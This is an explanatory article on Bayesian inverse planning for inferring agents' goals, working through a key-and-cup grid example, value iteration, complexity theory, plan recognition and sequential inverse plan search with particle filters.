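# The computational cost of Bayesian inverse planning and its approximations

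## What is inverse planning, and why should explicit goals help in a new environment?

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for inferring the goals of an agent (a person, animal, robot or computer program) from its actions. An observer lists the goals the agent might have, runs a model of planning for each one, and compares the resulting plans with what the agent did. Goals whose plans resemble the agent's actions become more probable. The observer can then predict what the agent will do in a new environment by planning for the inferred goal there. The exact method takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a planning problem for every goal on the list.

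The Bayesian formulation comes from cognitive science. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed it as an account of how people read each other's behavior. An earlier conference paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe), already contained most of the mathematics. Both papers explain the name by analogy with vision. A goal produces a plan and then actions, and the observer works back from the actions to the goal, just as seeing recovers a scene from the image it produces.

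### A grid with two objects

A small example can show every part of the method. In the map below, north is at the top. The agent starts at S, facing north. K is a key, C is a cup, and the # signs mark a wall with a gap at its western end.

```
row 4    .  .  K  .  .
row 3    .  #  #  #  #
row 2    .  .  S  .  .
row 1    C  .  .  .  .
```

A state is one complete configuration of the environment. Only the agent's position changes here, so a state is just the agent's cell. An action is a move of one cell north, south, east or west that the wall or the edge of the grid doesn't block, and each move costs 1. A goal is a condition the agent acts to bring about, here standing on the key's cell or on the cup's. A planner is an algorithm that takes a model of the environment, a state and a goal and returns actions that lead toward the goal. From S, the planner finds a six-step route to the key (two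 west, two north through the gap, two east) and several three-step routes to the cup.

The observer also needs a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A policy that always picked the best action would be too brittle, because a single wasted step would rule a goal out for good. Most work on inverse planning therefore uses the Boltzmann-rational policy, under which better actions are exponentially more probable:

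π(a | s, g, M) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a, g))

Here M is the environment, and Q(s, a, g) is minus the total cost of taking action a in state s and then following the shortest route to goal g. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. The agent moves at random when β = 0 and settles on the best action as β grows.

An agent at S that is after the key stays on the shortest route by going west, for a total cost of 6. Going east or south adds a move that it must later undo, which raises the total to 8. With β = 1, the three weights are e⁻⁶, e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁸. Dividing by the largest gives 1, 0.135 and 0.135, so the probability of going west is 1/1.271 = 0.787. For an agent after the cup, west and south are equally good and east is worse, so the probability of going west is 1/2.135 = 0.468.

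### From three steps to a goal

Before any observation the observer assigns each goal a prior probability, P(g), here one half each. The likelihood of a goal is the probability of the observed actions if the agent had that goal. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each goal once the actions are taken into account:

P(g | actions, M) ∝ P(g) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, g, M)

The likelihood is a product over time steps because the policy depends only on the current state and the goal. The sign ∝ means the observer still has to divide by the total over all goals so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the agent goes west twice and then north into the gap.

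| Observed step | Probability if the goal is the key | Probability if the goal is the cup | Posterior of the key after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| west | 0.787 | 0.468 | 0.63 |
| west | 0.787 | 0.468 | 0.74 |
| north | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.95 |

Multiplying down the columns gives a likelihood of 0.487 for the key and 0.023 for the cup. The priors are equal and cancel, so the posterior probability of the key is 0.487/(0.487 + 0.023), or about 0.95.

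The first two steps lie on a shortest route to both objects, but they favor the key because an agent seeking the cup had an equally short route south and would have taken it about half the time. The third step is much stronger evidence for the key, because the agent was one cell from the cup and moved away from it.

The answer depends on β and on the prior. With β = 2, the same three steps raise the probability of the key to 0.995, and with β = 0 they leave it at 0.5. The prior has a smaller effect here. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) give each goal a prior probability inversely proportional to the cost of reaching it. On this grid, that prior would favor the cup two to one and lower the final probability of the key to 0.91. They use the same Boltzmann-rational policy and note that it allows for random slips but does not fit an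 agent that plans badly in some consistent way.

Baker and colleagues tested how well inverse planning describes people's judgments. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through mazes with three marked objects, and paused each animation to ask which object the dot was heading for. Their best model, which allowed the agent's goal to change occasionally, correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings. But a crude rule based only on which object the latest movement pointed toward reached 0.96, so planning added little for inferring the current goal in an unchanging maze.

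### Moving the wall

Prediction in a new environment is a different matter. Call the new environment M′. The probability of an action there is

P(a | s, M′) = Σ_g P(g | data, M) × π(a | s, g, M′)

where the data are the actions observed in M. The first factor is the posterior, which the observer worked out in the old environment and carries over. The second is a policy for that goal in the new environment, and to get it the observer has to run the planner again on the new map. Summing over goals keeps the observer's remaining doubt in the prediction: a goal with a posterior of 0.05 still contributes a twentieth of the forecast.

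The wall is now one cell further west, so the gap is at the eastern end, and the agent is back at S.

```
row 4    .  .  K  .  .
row 3    #  #  #  #  .
row 2    .  .  S  .  .
row 1    C  .  .  .  .
```

The shortest route to the key is still six steps long, but it now starts east. The new policy for an agent seeking the key assigns probability 0.787 to east and 0.107 each to west and south. The policy for the cup has not changed, and assigns only 0.063 to east. The observer weights the two policies by the posterior and predicts east with probability 0.954 × 0.787 + 0.046 × 0.063 = 0.75, and west with probability 0.12.

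A direct behavior model, by contrast, predicts actions from past behavior without representing a goal or running a planner. If it has seen the agent fetch the key many times in M, it will have learned that at S, facing the wall, the agent turns left about 79 percent of the time. As long as the wall stays put, this is a good prediction, and inverse planning does no better, giving the left turn 77 percent after the three observed steps. Once the wall moves, inverse planning drops to 12 percent, but the direct model stays at 79 percent because nothing in its experience tied the left turn to the position of the gap. A direct model that took the map as an input and had seen many maps might learn the connection.

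Adding goals to such a model solves the problem only if the model also plans afresh for the goal, which requires a model of how the new environment works. Baker and colleagues criticized an earlier approach that learned a separate policy for each goal from observation. It could infer goals and predict actions in a fixed environment, but it needed many observations to learn the policies, and they could not adapt when the environment changed.

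Robots can make the same mistake as the direct model. *World Action Planner* (2026) tested π0.5, a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations, on pick-and-place tasks in which the objects had been moved. In the failed runs of one task, picking up a chocolate pudding, the arm repeatedly reached for the pudding's old position and closed its gripper there.

Infants seem to do better. In studies by the psychologists Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, one group of infants watched a colored circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. A second group saw the same curved jump with no obstacle in the way. Both groups then saw the obstacle off to one side, with the circle taking either its old curved path or a straight one. The first group looked longer at the curved path, which psychologists read as surprise, and the second group looked equally at both. Baker and colleagues used these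 studies as a test case for the Bayesian model, which produced the same pattern. After jumps over an obstacle, it gave the straight path a much higher probability than the curved one. After jumps with no obstacle, it favored a more complicated goal, reaching the object by way of a particular point in the air, and gave the two paths similar probabilities.

### What the prediction takes for granted

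That second group points to a difficulty that also arises in the grid. The observer could consider a third goal, which is to visit the cell just below the western gap and then fetch the key. In the old environment, this goal fits the three observed steps as well as the plain key goal does, since both give each step a probability of 0.787. In the new environment, it sends the agent west. If the observer gives this goal a prior of 0.10 and splits the rest evenly between the key and the cup, the predicted probability of going east falls from 0.75 to 0.64. Watching more trips from below the wall would not help, because in the old environment every one of them has to pass through that cell. The observer can distinguish the two goals only by their priors or by watching a trip that starts above the wall.

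Baker and colleagues studied how people handle this ambiguity. They showed 23 participants complete trips through a maze, some with a detour through the same midpoint, and asked which of two routes the agent would take from a new starting place. People grew more confident in a hidden subgoal when the detour was long and when trips from different starting places passed through the same point. A model that allowed one subgoal on the way to the final goal correlated at 0.96 with their judgments. The rule based on the latest movement, which had done so well before, managed 0.54 even after the researchers extended it to make such predictions. A model in which the agent could only have a single fixed destination came out at −0.03, worse than the crude rule. So explicit goals can help a great deal with new situations, but only if the observer's list includes the right kind of goal. (These figures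 measure agreement with human judgments, and people can be wrong about an agent too.)

The same ambiguity is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, a neighboring field that infers a numerical reward function from behavior, whereas inverse planning usually infers a goal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) explains that the reason to infer a reward is that copying the observed policy into a new environment can fail. But even when the policy is known perfectly, many rewards fit it, and the best behavior under each can differ once the environment changes. The paper proposes planning with an average over a bounded part of this set of rewards. This is reasonable when nothing else is known, but it can't supply information that was missing from the behavior.

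The prediction also depends on what the agent believes. The calculation above assumed that the agent knows where the wall is now. An agent that had not noticed the change would set off to the west, as the direct behavior model predicts, even though its goal was still the key. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a general version of this point for agents that choose whatever their internal model of the world rates best. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects correctly. Two internal models fit everything an observer could have seen, but they recommend opposite treatments for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Behavior in one environment can sometimes rule out certain choices in another, but in this example it rules out neither treatment.

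This matters for predicting how trained AI systems will behave outside the situations in which they were tested. Tests can never cover every situation, and the Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that systems that behave almost identically in training may act very differently in deployment if their motivations differ. Inferring goals helps with prediction only if trained systems have fairly stable goals, and there is some evidence from small mazes that they can. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek one object at a time and then offered them pairs of objects. A single score per object was enough to predict which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing.

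## Why does exact inference require solving so many planning problems?

In the key-and-cup example, the observer could find every cost by counting cells on the map. In a larger environment a computer has to find the costs by planning, and the amount of work depends on how many goals the observer considers, how hard it is to plan for one of them, and how many environments the observer has to plan in. Exact inference computes the posterior by evaluating every candidate goal under the assumed model of the agent, so these quantities multiply:

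total cost ≈ (number of goals) × (cost of planning for one goal) × (number of environments)

The last factor counts the environments in which the observer watched the agent and also those for which it wants a prediction.

### One action and its alternatives

Judging even a single step requires planning to find the cost of every available action, because the Boltzmann-rational policy compares each action with all the others. The agent at S went west, toward the key, and that step had a probability of 0.787 only because east and south cost 8 each, against 6 for west. If the wall had a second gap at its eastern end, going east would also cost 6, and the same step west would have a probability of only 0.468.

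Each of these costs includes the best route from the neighboring cell to the goal. To judge one step, the observer therefore needs the best route to the key and the best route to the cup after each of three possible moves. The observer can't get all of these routes from the agent's path, because the agent took only one of the moves. The observer also has to plan for the goal the agent ignored, since it needed routes to the cup to give the step north a probability of 0.107 under the cup goal. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, point out that this kind of observer has to compute an optimal plan or policy for every goal in advance, which they call "deeply intractable" outside the simplest problems.

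### Value iteration

Value iteration, which Richard Bellman introduced in 1957, is a standard planner for this job. For one goal, it finds the cost of the best route from every state at once. V(s) is the current estimate of that cost from state s.

1. Set V(s) to 0 for every state.
2. For each state except the goal, try every available action. Add the action's own cost to the V of the state it leads to, and make the smallest of these sums the new V(s).
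3. Repeat step 2 until no value changes.

One pass through all the states is a sweep. As a formula, sweep k + 1 computes

V_{k+1}(s) = min_a [ c(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · V_k(s′) ]

where c(s, a) is the cost of the action and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′. In the grid every move has one certain result, so the sum has a single term. With the key as the goal, the values after three sweeps are:

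```
row 4    2  1  0  1  2
row 3    3  #  #  #  #
row 2    3  3  3  3  3
row 1    3  3  3  3  3
```

The cells within three moves of the key already have their final values. A 3 anywhere else means only that the key is at least three moves away. Each further sweep extends the correct region by one move, and since the southeastern corner is nine moves from the key, the ninth sweep completes the table:

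```
row 4    2  1  0  1  2
row 3    3  #  #  #  #
row 2    4  5  6  7  8
row 1    5  6  7  8  9
```

From S, going west costs 1 plus the 5 in the next cell, for a total of 6, and going east or south costs 1 plus 7, for a total of 8. The policy uses these totals. The table doesn't apply to the cup, so the observer has to start again from zeros for that goal.

With M actions and N states, a sweep takes on the order of MN² steps, because in general an action could lead to any state (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that sweeps are faster when each action has only a few possible results. In the grid, a sweep takes only MN steps.

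The number of sweeps is harder to determine. Many planning problems discount the future by multiplying each reward or penalty by a number γ below 1 for every step of delay. More sweeps are necessary as γ approaches 1, because distant events then matter more. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) constructs problems with m state-action pairs in which value iteration takes more than eᵐ/(−ln γ) sweeps to find the best policy. With only 20 state-action pairs and γ = 0.9, that is over four billion sweeps.

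Inverse planning can mostly avoid this problem because it doesn't need to know exactly which action is best. If every Q-value is within ε of the truth, the Boltzmann probability of an action is off by a factor of at most e^(2βε), or about 2 percent when β = 1 and ε = 0.01. Feinberg and He (2020) prove much better bounds for policies that are only nearly optimal in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*. Once the discount, the size of the rewards and the permitted error are fixed, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state-action pairs, so the main difficulty is then the number of states.

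### How the numbers grow

For example, a 10×10 grid might contain seven objects, each a key or a door. A key is either on the floor or in the agent's hands, and a door is either open or closed. The agent picks up keys and opens doors by walking into them, so it still has only four actions. The 100 cells and 2⁷ = 128 combinations of object conditions give 12,800 states. If 100 sweeps are enough, planning for one goal takes 12,800 × 4 × 100 = 5.12 million updates, and planning for 20 goals takes about 102 million.

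A computer that makes a billion updates per second finishes this in a tenth of a second. But adding ten two-state objects multiplies the number of states by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The number of goals can grow in the same way. If the new objects are items the agent might want to collect, and its goal could be any nonempty set of them, there are 1,023 possible goals.

| Environment | States | Updates per goal | Goals | Time for all goals |
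|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 objects | 12,800 | 5.12 million | 20 | 0.1 seconds |
| 17 objects | 13.1 million | 5.24 billion | 20 | 1.7 minutes |
| 17 objects, of which the agent wants any set of 10 | 13.1 million | 5.24 billion | 1,023 | 1.5 hours |
| 27 objects, of which the agent wants any set of 20 | 13.4 billion | 5.37 trillion | 1,048,575 | 178 years |

These planning problems cover only one layout. If somebody moves a wall, the values can change in every state whose best route ran past it, and the observer has to solve the problems again. The observer could save time by planning in the new layout only for goals that still look likely, but the inference would no longer be exact. In the earlier example, dropping the cup (posterior 0.05) would have moved the forecast for going east from 0.75 to 0.79, which is a small error.

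Value iteration also does unnecessary work when the world is deterministic. A breadth-first search backward from the goal finds the same values in a single pass, which removes the factor of 100. A search forward from a given state finds the distance to every goal at once, which saves computation when there are few observed steps and many goals. The work in both searches still grows with the number of states, and when actions have uncertain results, the observer generally needs a separate policy for each goal.

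Another way to limit the computation is to assume that the agent plans only a little at each step. Under this assumption, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the complexity of exact inference as O(GBT), where G is the number of goals, B is the number of search iterations allowed per step, and T is the number of observed steps. The formula doesn't include the size of the state space, so the remaining difficulty is the number of goals. In the paper's experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell an English word, and exact inference had to consider between 145 and 807 words, depending on the blocks. With the paper's limit of 100 iterations per step, inference over 807 words and ten observed moves would take about 807,000 search iterations.

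### What complexity theory proves

Complexity theory helps answer whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the explosion. It sorts problems by how the resources they need grow with the length of the input. The class P contains problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. NP contains problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. If a PSPACE-complete problem had a polynomial-time algorithm, P and PSPACE would be the same class, which hardly anyone believes.

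*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyzes a very simple kind of classical planning. The world is a finite list of conditions that are each true or false, every action has fixed effects, and the planner knows the starting state completely. Deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether a plan of at most k steps does. This holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

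The proof that planning is PSPACE-complete has two parts. The first shows that the problem is in PSPACE. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ states, so a shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, because a longer one would visit some state twice. To test for a plan of a given length, an algorithm can try every state as the halfway point and test each half the same way, which takes little memory but a lot of time. In the second part, Bylander translated the steps of a computer with limited memory into planning actions, so a planner that was always fast could solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

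The difficulty comes partly from actions that undo things. If actions can make conditions true but never false, the problem is only NP-complete. If each action has only positive preconditions and changes a single condition, it can be solved in polynomial time. When each action has one precondition and one effect, planning is NP-hard, but it is not known whether the problem belongs to NP. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, searched by computer for the worst cases of this kind and found that with six conditions, and so 64 states, no shortest plan takes more than 39 actions.

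When actions have uncertain results, the planning problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each result, and costs or rewards. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding an optimal policy is complete for P. Polynomial-time algorithms exist, but spreading the work for one problem over many processors probably won't speed it up much. (An observer can still give each goal its own processor.)

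This result can't be compared directly with PSPACE because the two theorems measure the input differently. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis assume a table that lists every state, whereas Bylander's input is a short description in terms of conditions. The last grid in the table above has 13.4 billion states, but a page of text could describe it. For such compact descriptions, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that computing the optimal policy provably takes more than polynomial time.

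Better algorithms for the table version wouldn't change this. Littman and colleagues explain that linear programming, a general method for optimizing under linear constraints, can solve Markov decision processes in polynomial time. The number of steps in the algorithms they describe depends on how many digits the costs and probabilities have. They note that an algorithm that removed this dependence for linear programs would also remove it for Markov decision processes. Even then, the running time would grow with the number of states.

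Goal inference can be hard even without planning. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) assumes that the observer already knows the probability of each action under each goal. Inference is then fast for the models that Baker and colleagues tested, in which the agent pursues one goal at a time, but it becomes NP-hard when the agent can pursue several goals at once. In the proof, each possible goal is a yes-or-no variable and each observed action is a logical condition on a few of these variables, so finding a combination of goals that explains the actions means solving a logic problem known to be NP-hard.

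Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, then asked which restrictions make the problem easy. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, restate their results, which concern three quantities: the number of goals an agent may pursue at once, the number of values each goal can take, and the ambiguity of the behavior (one minus the probability of the best explanation). Inference is tractable if the number of values per goal and at least one of the other two quantities are small. Observing few actions doesn't make inference tractable, even when few actions are available and there are either few simultaneous goals or few values per goal. These results leave out the computation needed for planning, which an observer must also do.

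Worst-case theorems rule out an algorithm that is fast on every input, but they don't measure how often the slow inputs occur. A kitchen or an office is unlikely to resemble a computer encoded as a planning problem. Bylander made a similar point, citing other work of his that found most planning problems easy to solve under certain assumptions about how they arise. The difficulty also depends heavily on what the planner has to find. In the blocks world, where an agent rearranges stacks of blocks, finding some plan is easy because the agent can put every block on the table and then build the stacks it wants. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, and this is the problem the Boltzmann policy involves, since it is built on shortest routes.

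Blokpoel's thesis cites a proof that even approximating the most probable explanation in a Bayesian network is intractable in the worst case. A fast method therefore has to rely on some property of ordinary cases that makes them easier than the worst ones.

### Plan recognition with ordinary planners

In automated planning, Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009) showed how to infer goals without computing a value for every state. For each goal, it compared the cost of the best plan that fits the observations with the cost of the best plan overall, and kept the goal as a candidate only if the two were equal. If the agent takes even one unnecessary step, this rule eliminates its actual goal.

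A year later they made the method probabilistic. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, ask a planner for two costs per goal: that of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and that of the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood of the goal is

P(actions | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ))

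On the small grid, the agent went west twice and then north. The shortest route to the key that includes these moves takes 6 steps, and the shortest one that avoids the full sequence takes 8, because it dips into row 1. So Δ = −2, and with β = 1 the likelihood is 0.88. For the cup, a route that includes the three moves has to double back and takes 5 steps, while the direct route takes 3. That gives Δ = 2 and a likelihood of 0.12. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the key is 0.88. The step-by-step calculation gave 0.95 because the Boltzmann policy scores every choice along the observed route, whereas this method scores the route as a whole.

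The example took four planner calls, and 20 goals would take 40. Each call can use any fast planner for deterministic problems, and a good one visits only a small part of the state space. In the worst case, a call is still as hard as Bylander's theorem implies. The approach assumes that the agent and the observer both know the starting state completely. It also handles irreversible mistakes badly, as Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out. If an agent that wants a gem uses its only key on the wrong door, no plan with this action can reach the gem, so the agent's true goal gets a probability of zero.

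Later methods make fewer planner calls. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) needs one call per goal instead of two, and also handles actions with several possible results. If an observer updates the posterior after every step, a simple implementation repeats all the calls each time. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes how Vered and Kaminka reduced this repetition by using heuristics to judge whether a new observation could change the ranking of the goals and to discard goals that had become implausible.

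Landmarks can replace the planner calls. A landmark is a condition that every plan for a goal must satisfy at some point. On any trip from S to the key, the agent must pass through the cell below the gap, the gap itself, two cells in row 4 and the key's own cell. After three moves it has reached two of these five landmarks. The only landmark for the cup is the cup's cell, which the agent hasn't reached. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) ranks goals by this sort of progress, which takes very little computation to update. The resulting score measures how complete each goal is, not how probable the actions are under a model of the agent. To predict what the agent will do on a new map, the observer still has to plan there.

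### Planning inside a sampling loop

The problem is worse in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function. This function may assign a different number to every state, so there are infinitely many candidates and they can't all be checked one by one. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced the Bayesian form in 2007, used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly among the candidates and visits the more probable ones more often.

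In each round, the algorithm slightly changes the current reward function and solves the planning problem for the changed reward. It has to solve this problem because the likelihood of the observed actions depends on the optimal Q-values, which depend on the reward everywhere. If the changed reward has a higher posterior probability than the old one, the algorithm adopts it. Otherwise, it adopts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. After many rounds, the rewards it has visited approximate the posterior. On the grid with seven objects, 10,000 rounds of 5.12 million updates come to about 51 billion updates. Starting each round from the previous values would reduce this number, since the reward has changed only a little, but every round would still require planning.

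Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review several attempts to get it out. The most effective idea, which their own method shares, is to search over Q-values instead of rewards. Going from a reward to its Q-values takes a whole planning run, but the opposite direction takes one subtraction per state and action:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

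where the expectation E is over the next state s′. On the small grid, without discounting, going west from S has a Q-value of −6 and the best action in the next cell has −5, so the reward for the move is −1. This is indeed the cost of one step.

Searching over Q-values works less well when the candidates are a list of goals. Almost any set of Q-values corresponds to some reward function, but very few correspond to a reward for reaching one particular object, so the search would almost never find a goal on the list. Prediction also still requires planning, because Q-values depend on the layout. After a wall moves, the observer has to plan on the new map with the inferred rewards.

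### Beliefs and other agents

So far the agent has known its environment. If the agent might be mistaken, the observer has to consider what it believes as well as what it wants. Suppose the agent may think each of four doors is locked or unlocked. There are 16 possible sets of beliefs, which combine with 20 goals to make 320 hypotheses. Each hypothesis has its own planning problem, set on the map the agent has in mind.

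An agent that knows it is uncertain about its surroundings is even harder to model, because its best plan may begin with gathering information. The plan must then include a response to everything the agent might observe. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this partially observed planning problem is PSPACE-complete even when the input lists every state. They also showed that an agent most likely can't carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even with unlimited computation beforehand.

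Other agents also add hypotheses. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, modeled how people recognize that one agent is helping or hindering another, for example in getting up a hill or opening a box. A helper's goal depends on the other agent's goal, so the observer has to work out what the other agent would do before planning for the helper. The state must include both agents' positions, which increases the number of states in the larger grid from 12,800 to 1.28 million. If the first agent has 20 possible goals and the second may help, hinder or pursue one of the same 20 goals, there are 440 combinations. Planning for all of them takes 2,200 times as many updates as the original 102 million. If the first agent also expects help and plans around it, its policy depends on the helper's policy. Each level of anticipation adds another round of planning.

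## How does sequential inverse plan search avoid planning to the end?

Sequential inverse plan search (SIPS), which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced in 2020, plans a short way ahead of the agent and plans further only if the agent gets that far. Value iteration, by contrast, finds the best action for every state before the observer has seen the agent take a step. SIPS reduces the computation needed to plan for one goal, but not the number of goals to consider.

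Sequential inverse plan search saves computation by modeling the agent as planning part of the way, acting, and then planning again, as people often do. An observer who uses this model never needs to look further ahead than the agent does. If the agent instead worked out its whole route before moving, the observer would have to do the same to predict its first step.

### An agent that plans a little at a time

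The model of the agent is a loop:

1. If the current plan covers the agent's present state, the agent takes the next action in the plan.
2. If the plan has run out, or the agent is in a state that the plan didn't foresee, the agent draws a random search budget and searches for a way forward from where it is.
3. When the budget runs out, the agent adds the path to the last state it selected to its plan, even if that state is far from the goal, and returns to step 1.

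The budget, η, is the largest number of states that the search may explore. It comes from a negative binomial distribution:

η ~ NegativeBinomial(r, q)

This is like flipping a biased coin after each state. The coin comes up "continue" with probability q and "stop" otherwise. The agent gives up after r stops, and η is the number of times "continue" came up. Most of the experiments used r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives an average budget of rq/(1 − q) = 38 states. The most common budgets are 18 and 19. About 4 percent of searches end within five states, and about 4 percent reach 100 or more.

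The search itself is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. A* keeps a list of states that it has found but not yet explored, and scores each one by

f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

where c(s) is the cost of the path from the start of the search to state s, and h(s, g) is a heuristic, meaning a quick estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest score. The agent in the model chooses at random, with a preference for low scores:

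P(explore s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g)/γ)

The parameter γ sets how noisy the search is. For example, an agent at S on the original grid, with the gap in the west, might want the key. If its heuristic were the true remaining distance, the cells to the west, east and south would score 6, 8 and 8. With γ = 1, the agent would explore west first with probability 0.787. The Boltzmann policy gave the same probability, but for a step on the map instead of a step in the agent's search. With γ = 0.1, the usual setting in the experiments, the agent would almost always explore west first.

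Manhattan distance is a cruder heuristic that counts the rows and columns between two cells and ignores walls. It gives all three cells a score of 4, so a search that stops after one of them is equally likely to send the agent east, south or west.

The agent in SIPS makes different mistakes from a Boltzmann agent, which knows the best action but sometimes chooses a worse one, independently at each step. The SIPS agent follows its plan exactly, but the plan may be bad because the search ended too soon. It can therefore walk the wrong way for several steps and then turn around when it plans again.

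### Planning only when the plan runs out

The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. The observer runs a new search for a hypothesis only under the conditions in step 2 of the agent's loop. If a hypothesis has the plan "west, west", the observer can compare that plan with the first two observed steps without further planning.

On the 10×10 grid with seven objects, value iteration needed about 102 million updates for 20 goals. With 10 hypotheses per goal, SIPS would have 200 hypotheses, and their first searches would explore about 200 × 38 = 7,600 states in total. Even if every hypothesis needed a new search of that size at each of 50 steps, the total would be about 380,000 states.

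Adding ten more two-state objects multiplies the work of value iteration by 1,024, but the search budget stays the same. However, a search of 38 states covers less of the way to a distant goal, so the observer depends more on the heuristic to identify promising unfinished plans.

### The particle-filter cycle

Since the budget and the search are both random, an agent with a single goal can form many different plans. Computing the exact posterior would require adding up all of them:

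P(g | o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(g) × Σ ∏ P(plan | state, previous plan, g) × P(action | state, plan) × P(next state | state, action) × P(observation | next state)

The product runs over time steps, and the sum runs over every possible sequence of plans, actions and states. The last factor allows for an imperfect view of the agent by the observer. The sum has far too many terms to compute except in tiny problems.

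SIPS approximates the posterior with a particle filter, also called sequential Monte Carlo. Each particle is a weighted hypothesis made up of a goal, a partial plan and the states that plan has led to so far. The total weight of the particles with a given goal estimates that goal's posterior probability.

An example with four particles shows the cycle. The observer first samples a goal for each particle from the prior. Suppose two particles get the key and two get the cup, all with equal weight. The observer then runs the agent model for one step for each particle. This step includes a search because no particle has a plan yet. Suppose the four searches produce the plans in the table below.

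Next, the observer sees the agent one cell west of S and multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that observation. In this example, the observation comes from an imperfect camera, which is seven times as likely to report a position if the agent is there as if it is anywhere else. The weights are then in the ratio 7 : 1 : 1 : 1, and dividing each by their total gives the last column.

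| Particle | Goal | Plan | Position after one step | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | key | west, west | west of S | 0.7 |
| B | key | east | east of S | 0.1 |
| C | cup | south, west | south of S | 0.1 |
| D | cup | south | south of S | 0.1 |

The estimated probability of the key is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. With so few particles, this estimate depends heavily on chance. If the search for particle B had gone west, the estimate would have been 0.875.

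The weights are also very uneven, so the observer is spending three quarters of its particles on hypotheses that fit badly. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = 1 / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size here is 1/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1/0.52, or about 1.9. It would be 4 if all four particles had equal weights of 0.25, and 1 if a single particle had all the weight.

When the effective sample size falls below a chosen fraction of the number of particles, the observer resamples. It draws four new particles from the old ones, picking each with a probability equal to its weight, and gives the new particles equal weights. With a threshold of one half, the example qualifies because 1.9/4 is 0.48. Particle A will have 2.8 copies on average, and each of the others 0.4. (The timed experiments used a threshold of one quarter and at least 30 particles.)

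Resampling moves computation to the hypotheses that fit the observed actions, but it can delete a goal by chance. The two cup particles have a combined weight of 0.2, so there is a 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, chance that none of the four draws picks either of them. If the agent then turned toward the cup, the observer would have no particle that explains the move.

The danger was greater in the experiments because their observation noise model made a position one cell off about 3,000 times less probable than the correct one. A single wrong step could therefore reduce a particle's weight to almost zero.

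### Rejuvenation

After resampling, SIPS can rejuvenate the particles by proposing a change to each one and randomly accepting or rejecting it. It flips a coin for each particle to choose between two kinds of change.

One kind replaces the particle's goal. It is more likely to propose goals that are close to the agent's latest observed position, according to the heuristic, and it then draws a new plan for the proposed goal from the start of the episode. This can bring back a goal that resampling deleted. In the example, the agent's Manhattan distance is now two cells to the cup and three to the key. If the probability of proposing a goal falls exponentially with distance, the probability is 0.73 for the cup and 0.27 for the key.

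The acceptance rule has to correct for this preference, or nearby goals would end up with too many particles. If the change replaces a copy of particle A by a cup particle, the probability of accepting it is

min(1, (0.27/0.73) × (fit of the new plan / fit of the old plan))

A cup plan that begins by going west fits the observation as well as particle A does, so the probability of accepting it is 0.37. A cup plan that begins by going south fits one seventh as well, which lowers the probability to 0.05.

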